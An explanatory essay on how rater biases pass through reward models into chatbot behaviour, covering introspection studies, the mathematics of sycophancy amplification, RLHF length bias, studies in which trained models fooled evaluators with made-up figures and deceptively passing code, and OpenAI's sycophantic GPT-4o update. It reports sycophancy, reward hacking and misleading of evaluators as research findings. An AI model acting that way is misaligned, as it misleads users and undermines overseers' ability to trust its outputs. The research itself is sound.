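Developers may not be able to find out which cues sway raters by asking them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

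In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, though these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said these traits had made them dislike him. Hosking's raters may have done something similar when they reported extra factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt.

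Judgment researchers test self-knowledge more systematically. They infer statistically how much weight a judge gives each cue, ask the judge to describe those weights, and compare the two (Rakow, 2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*). Both are estimates, so a mismatch can come from a poor statistical model as well as from poor self-knowledge. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, regression weights reproduced people's judgments better than the weights those people stated. Predictions from the two sets of weights agreed closely for people who said they simply added up the cues.

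Ordinary regression may misdescribe people who don't add up cues. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated stocks based on 11 factors. For both, the effect of one factor often depended on the others.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) allowed for such shortcuts and found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average participant, the stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

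About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). The team also paid other people to infer a participant's weights from that participant's choices. These observers were less accurate than the participants themselves, so the participants probably weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

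Raters of AI answers have a harder task than the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who were given a list of all nine attributes and told beforehand to notice how they were choosing. Raters get no such list, and some of the cues that sway them don't sound like good reasons. A rater might admit to liking answers with lists, but few would say they chose an answer because it sounded confident or agreed with them. In Cheng's experiments, many people called an AI "objective" when it took their side.

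### Do raters' explanations fit their choices?

Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their algorithm had found. For each pair of answers, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features, which are those on which the answers differed most. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the team substituted four random inactive features.

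The comparison shows that raters often mention real differences between the answers. One rater, for example, chose a plan for a bike tour because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the list was one of the active features. But a match is much weaker evidence that raters know their own weights:

- A feature is active because the answers differ on it, whether or not it affected the choice. The rater might have chosen the same bike tour if it had come in paragraphs.
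- One match out of four is enough. A rater swayed mostly by length could mention the list and still count as a match.
- The direction doesn't matter. Under GPT-5's instructions, a rater who liked an answer's discussion of AI matches the feature "does not discuss AI".
- The explanations don't say how much each reason counted, so nobody can compare them with the size of a weight.

A failed match doesn't prove that a rater lacks self-knowledge either, since many explanations are short and a rater may leave out a reason that seems obvious. Xu and colleagues compared experts and crowdworkers by counting the reasons they gave, so the same doubts apply. Experts may mention accuracy more often than crowdworkers do without giving it correspondingly more weight.

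Community Alignment could support a stricter test if enough of the raters who explained their choices made many choices. Researchers could use one set of choices to estimate how much weight each rater gives to lists, then check whether the raters with the largest weights mention lists most often when explaining other choices. A rater who regularly cited layout but gave lists almost no weight would fail this test despite passing the existing check.

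## How does a rater's weight on a cue become a model's behaviour?

A rater who gives too much weight to a firm tone affects a chatbot in two steps. First, the reward model learns to predict the rater's choices, including the mistaken ones. Training then makes the chatbot produce more answers with high predicted ratings. Psychologists were studying the first step long before anyone trained a chatbot.

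### Can a model of a judge beat the judge?

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings and used its predictions in place of the ratings, a technique psychologists call *judgmental bootstrapping*. The regressions never used the patients' diagnoses, yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists the predictions matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.31 for the predictions.

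The lens equation explains the improvement. A regression applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its achievement is G × Re, and its advantage over the judge is

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the regression's loss if the judge noticed something useful that the measured cues don't capture. In the earlier two-cue example, a model of the rater would raise achievement from 0.21 to 0.31, but a rater who sometimes spotted real errors reached 0.34 and would do better than the model.

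In most studies, a linear model of a judge is more accurate than the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgment tasks and found that the model was more accurate in 42 of them, with an average gain of 0.07 across all tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but they found no clear evidence that expertise caused the difference.

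Bootstrapping leaves G unchanged because the model uses the judge's own weights. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. Goldberg's data also suggest that modelling helps less once ratings have been averaged. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a regression fitted to that mean correlated at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise that modelling could remove. A reward model fitted to thousands of raters is closer to this averaged case. It may well beat a single hurried rater, but there is less reason to expect it to beat the whole group.

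Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights outperform judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. Much of the benefit therefore comes from consistency, and a weight that is too large or too small may do limited harm. A weight with the wrong sign is more serious, because a consistent model will then always reward a cue that indicates a poor output.

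### From reward to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out what happens in the second step. As described earlier, the best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales. From this, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for how much any behaviour changes on a given prompt:

change = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

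The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting policy's answers to that prompt. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high value of e^(β × reward). When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the expression simplifies:

change ≈ β × Cov(behaviour, reward)

Suppose a user says that pellagra comes from a lack of thiamine. The starting policy agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%. The reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. At β = 1, each agreeing answer's probability is multiplied by e, or 2.72, before rescaling:

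(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.54

The policy now agrees 54% of the time, and 76% at β = 2. The approximation for weak pressure gives 51% and 72%, so it's fairly close even here.

The effect also depends on how confident the starting policy is. If it agreed with the user in only 1% of its answers, the same reward would raise the rate to 2.7% at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes is nearly immune. That holds only under moderate optimisation pressure. At β = 5, the policy that began at 1% would agree 60% of the time.

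Strong pressure can reverse the direction of the change, because the average of e^(β × reward) depends more on the few highest-scoring answers as β grows. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 3. Agreement has the lower average score, so weak pressure reduces it, from 30% to 26% at β = 0.5. At β = 2 it rises to 71%, nearly all of it in the persuasive form. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly conclude that training on this reward model reduces sycophancy.

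### The two-cue example under training

The same formula shows what happens to the rater who trusts a confident tone. That rater gave evidence a weight of 0.3 and tone a weight of 0.6, while their validities were 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that the reward model has learned the rater's weights exactly, and that evidence and tone vary independently across the starting policy's answers, each following a bell curve. Multiplying by e^(β × reward) then moves the average of each cue by β times its weight. At β = 1, evidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations and tone by 0.6. The effects on the predicted rating and on correctness, also in standard deviations, are:

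rise in predicted rating = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.45

rise in correctness = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21

Tone accounts for four-fifths of the rise in rating but less than a third of the rise in correctness, which is 0.21. The rater's achievement is also 0.21 when C is 0, because both equal G × Re × Rs. An equally consistent rater with ideal weights would have raised correctness by 0.34.

If tone had a validity of −0.3 instead, correctness would change by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.03. The predicted rating would still rise by 0.45, so a developer who watched only the ratings couldn't distinguish the two cases. A negative validity is plausible, since Hosking's team found about twice as many factual errors in authoritative answers as in cautious ones.

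Training can conflict with the true goal even when every cue is valid. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, for almost any imperfect reward, some change in the policy raises that reward while lowering the true one. The exceptions are trivial, such as a rescaled version of the true reward. In the original example, raising tone by 0.6 while cutting evidence by 0.2 would increase the predicted rating by 0.30 and reduce correctness by 0.04. Unconstrained training wouldn't make that change, because more evidence also earns reward. A strict length limit might force it, if evidence takes up space and a firm tone doesn't.

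### Which preferences make a reward model favour agreement?

In this theory, training can amplify a preference for agreement but can't create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the preference back to the ratings. They use pairs in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. A 60% chance of preferring the agreeing answer counts as +0.41, and a 40% chance counts as −0.41.

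If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction. A positive average therefore means that weak training pressure makes the policy more sycophantic.

Real choices won't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so a second theorem allows for error. Suppose the true and predicted preferences on these pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement must then exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 to guarantee that agreement gets a higher reward. That corresponds to a preference of about 55%, so a modest bias is enough if the reward model fits well.

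Counting how often raters choose the agreeing answer can give a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% each win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the mean reward is lower for agreement than for correction. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

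The exact formula suggests that this exception is little reassurance, because the policy can stop giving the very bad agreeing answers and keep the rest, which score above the corrections. If it began by agreeing 30% of the time, it would agree 37% of the time at β = 1.

Raters who prefer agreement favour whichever side the user has taken, so balancing a dataset between opposing opinions doesn't remove this bias. If they reward responses that agree with the user, whether the user is on the left or the right, a reward model trained on their ratings will score agreement with either side more highly.

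Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias. Raters may like answers that seem supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and choose the answer that matches their own view. Shared misconceptions should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that these users' ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent workers, but they haven't tested this.

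### Selection instead of training

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. The formula replaces e^(β × reward) with a power of the answer's rank:

change = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N − 1))

Here U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than this one. As N grows, U^(N − 1) shrinks towards zero for all but the top-ranked answers.

In the thiamine example, where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With two answers, the chance of seeing agreement is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. With four it is 76%, and with sixteen it is over 99%.

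Only the order of the scores matters here, so a gap of 0.01 between the scores for agreement and correction would give the same results as a gap of 1. Under the training formula, a gap of 0.01 at β = 1 would raise agreement from 30% to only 30.2%. In practice, other differences between answers also affect their scores, so a small gap changes which answer scores higher only when the scores are otherwise close.

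### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models meet the condition. In some prompts, a user asked a factual question and added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models of different sizes, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

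The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. Results were similar across reward models and question sets.

The team then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The formula guarantees roughly this result if the same answers are used throughout, so the finding is useful because the pattern carried over to another model's answers. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting point.

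The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced warmer or less hedged answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. A few prompts also contain no clear false belief, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

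### A penalty that cancels the amplification

If the ratings can't be fixed, a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays as close as possible to the normal result of training without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer produces it:

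penalty = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward) for agreement / average of e^(β × reward) for correction)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the simple thiamine example, the penalty is 1 at every β and exactly cancels the extra reward. In the example with rare, persuasive agreeing answers, the penalty is zero at β = 0.5 and 0.86 at β = 2, so a developer who increased the pressure would have to recalculate it. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt is impractical, and the team also derives a single penalty for a whole set of prompts, which limits agreement on average.

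Even a perfect penalty only restores the rate at which the model endorsed false beliefs before training. A policy that started out endorsing the thiamine story 30% of the time would still do so afterwards. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. If it applied to every prompt, it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

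The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy under training pressure could learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

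### Unlimited data, exact training and a fixed reward

The theory assumes unlimited preference data, so that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models may exaggerate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one feature at a time. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

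Jargon is an example of how a slight preference in the data can become a strong one. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time. This is partly because, when two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model with even a tiny positive weight on jargon always scores the jargon-filled version higher, while raters choose it only slightly more than half the time. Best-of-N would then select the jargon-filled version almost every time.

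On average, people disfavoured the features while the reward models favoured them, a difference that arithmetic can't explain. It may have arisen because the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the source of the training data, and because the rewrites exaggerated each feature. Raters might like an occasional technical term and dislike a paragraph full of them. The reward models had apparently learned that more of a feature is better, which was roughly true of the answers they had been trained on but false of the rewrites.

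Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as part of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. The results of Bharadwaj's team suggest that reward modelling can also add errors, but in their tests the reward models and the human judges favoured flattering answers at similar rates. Reward models' exaggeration of human preferences may therefore matter more for jargon and vagueness than for agreement.

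More data would not solve every problem either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same choices, so a misleading feature can be indistinguishable from a useful one. They also note that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a test that checks only rankings can't show how far the policy will move.

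The second assumption is that training finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding it for agreeing about poetry could also make it agree more about vitamins. Training may also stop well short of the optimum, in which case the formula overestimates the change.

The third assumption, that the reward is fixed, holds for a single round of training, but companies usually repeat the process with new ratings. Repeating it can correct excesses that raters notice, such as very strong flattery, but not errors they still miss, such as a confident but false claim about thiamine.

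### When a cue stops being a good sign

The two-cue example also assumes that the validities stay the same during training, so correctness rises by 0.21 for every unit of β, without limit. But at β = 5, the average tone would be three standard deviations above its starting point, firmer than all but about one in 740 of the original answers. Those answers therefore contain almost no evidence about whether firmness and accuracy are still related at that level.

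In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as occurring when a substitute reward correlates with the true reward across the starting policy's behaviour, but optimising the substitute leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and in RLHF. They also prove that the weaker the original correlation, the closer the policy must stay to its starting point to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

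A cue can lose its validity even without such extremes. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions it receives and is always right on those and always wrong on the rest. It cites a source in 80% of its answers when it knows and 30% when it doesn't. A rater who trusts citations does well at first, because 73% of cited answers are right. Now suppose that the reward is 1 for a citation and 0 without one. The exact formula gives these results:

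| β | Cites a source when it knows | Cites a source when it doesn't | Cited answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 1 | 92% | 54% | 63% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 52% |

The model answers half the questions correctly throughout training. Citations originally indicated which questions it could answer, but training compares answers to the same question, and these are either all right or all wrong. Rewarding citations therefore increases citations but not accuracy. If some answers to a question were right and others wrong, and the right ones had more citations, training would also improve accuracy. For the same reason, the gains in the two-cue example require evidence to be a sign of quality among answers to the same prompt, not just across prompts.

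Economists describe a similar process when a signal becomes easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would succeed. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

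*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and weaker researchers may use AI more, but either way a reader who still takes complex prose as a good sign will be misled.

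Both studies concern people who write with AI, not models trained on ratings, but the same reasoning applies to those models. A person who looks for a source for the thiamine claim will probably discover the mistake, but a model can attach a citation without reading anything, so the citation is no longer evidence that anyone checked the claim.

Judges can respond by changing how much weight they give a cue. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an online labour platform introduced an AI writing tool. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' job histories, but someone rating two anonymous answers has no such history to consult.

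## Have models trained on ratings learned to look right rather than be right?

To show that training has taught a model to look right rather than be right, researchers need to measure both how people rate its answers and how often the answers are correct, before and after training. Few studies have done this. Most measure only one of the two, or use an AI judge instead of people.

### How much of RLHF's gain comes from longer answers?

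Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF could be explained by length. They trained Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. RLCD used no raters. A language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under worse instructions was labeled as worse.

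The table shows what happened. The win rates are against the same model before RLHF, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

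For the third column, the team grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, or about 2% of the overall rise. That share is a rough figure because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few fell in the same range as answers from before training. When the team tripled the KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%.

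For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with a formula based only on an answer's length. The reward is highest at a target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Models trained this way won about as often as models trained with the reward model. With 500 prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The WebGPT results don't fit the idea that the judges simply liked long answers. The model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the normally trained one, and did nearly as well. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training for length had evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to add content instead. If so, some of the extra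 length was useful.

The judges were AI models set up to imitate human raters, and they may have had their own preference for length. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show that the longer answers were less accurate. It does give good reason to doubt that the policy learned much more from these reward models than it could have learned from a word count.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but across eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most of the training pairs were hard for the reward model to learn from, and its confident predictions were mainly for pairs in which raters had preferred the longer answer. When those predictions were wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer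 higher.

The team then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the new reward model predicted the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the earlier model had apparently learned little except length. Balancing worked well on Stack. The model trained with the balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and they beat the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time.

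Later work also suggests that RLHF can improve answers without lengthening them so much. *ODIN*, a 2024 paper, trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. The resulting policies balanced quality and length better than those trained with earlier methods. Long answers therefore seem to be a common but avoidable result of RLHF on this kind of data.

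### Did optimisation make Claude more sycophantic?

A model that endorses a false belief has made a mistake, whereas a longer answer may well be a better one. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023 (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat) and found that all of them were sycophantic. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, but the team had no matching assistants trained without it, so this test can't show that ratings caused the sycophancy.

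The team therefore tested what happened as optimisation pressure increased, using the reward model from Claude 2's training. That model was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness. For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful generated 32 answers, and the reward model selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32.

As the number of candidate answers grew, the chosen ones shifted less towards the user's suggestion and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who wrote a famous poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated such mistakes, and its feedback on people's arguments depended more on whether the user liked them.

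The poem mistakes may have changed in opposite directions because the starting models and prompts differed, and both matter in Shapira and colleagues' theory. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, the team kept the same reward model and the same 32 answers but began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. These better answers were already among the 32, but the reward model had not selected them without the added exchange.

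A test on the 266 misconceptions gives an idea of how often this happens in hard cases. The team told the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest ones, an ideal judge that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful. Claude 2's reward model picked one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a false reply when a truthful one was available.

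Across all the misconceptions, selecting replies with Claude 2's reward model still made them more truthful overall, but not by enough to remove sycophancy.

### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both correctness and human approval on two tasks with known answers, before and after training. In the first, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in a benchmark.

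For the reading task, the team trained two models, one with a reward model fitted to Arena votes and one with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

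The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had produced an output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Mistaken verdicts |
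|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes each time on the reading task, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

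Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then switched to defending the other, which made its wrong answers easier to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up figures for the benefit to the British and American economies, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

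The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and evaluators caught its mistake because it was easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models directly on correctness, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer additional wrong outputs. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

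### What could the model and the reward model see?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after 482. GPT-4o, given the full and shortened versions, classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models also scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

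A model trained this way can rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the critics reran the original code, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever letter that was. The models could then earn more reward only by arguing better for a guess.

The critics then repeated the setting that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The curves recorded during training show a larger rise, from 36% to 70%.

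To find out which change mattered, they put both faults back and kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and that decline was the critics' definition of reward hacking. The new model or the new instructions had removed the decline even with the faults in place, which contradicts the critics' claim that the faults entirely explain the original reward hacking.

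Chandna and colleagues' definition also leaves out the main worry, that a model may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. This may be happening when a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, but only human evaluators could show whether people are fooled. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the answers their retrained model still got wrong were more convincing than before. They had limited computing power, and each run took about three days on eight high-end chips.

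The original team replied in an earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025. They said that common training software shortens inputs in this way and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They added that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still consider the effect on evaluators unintended because, they said, they never prompted the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for it.

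The point about hurried people is reasonable, since paid raters often have only minutes, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The 2024 paper called its method standard and did not discuss either limitation. A table in an appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. A reader therefore couldn't have worked out what had happened.

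The measurements on people remain valid despite the critique. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment still supports the claim that training for approval can make errors more persuasive to careful people in a hurry when neither the model nor the reward can establish the truth. Conditions are much the same when a chatbot never learned some obscure fact and the person rating it has no time to look it up.

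The experiment no longer supports any estimate of how often ordinary RLHF does this. The critics' run shows that training on a reward model fitted to Arena votes can make a model much more accurate when both models have access to the facts.

The programming result is less affected. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward came from two tests the researchers chose, so this part of the study shows what happens when a model learns to pass the checks people usually make, not what it learns from their ratings.

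### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users could see this problem in ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

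The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

These votes came from users judging replies to their own messages, not from paid workers following instructions. OpenAI doesn't say what its main reward signal included. If it included paid ratings, they may have helped restrain the model. The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' own ratings produce more sycophantic models than independent raters' do. It doesn't test that conjecture, because OpenAI added the user votes to other signals and changed several things at once, including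 how the model used its memory of past conversations. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of sycophancy with and without the new reward.

Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Their only doubt is whether the 2024 experiment shows how much this happens when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

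Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the clicks were a poor guide. Results from OpenAI's other tests of behaviour were generally good too, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

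Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could tell from early use that something had gone wrong. Flattery this strong is easy to notice once enough people see it, but a model that had become only slightly more willing to endorse users' mistakes might have stayed in service much longer.

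### Tuning a model to win votes

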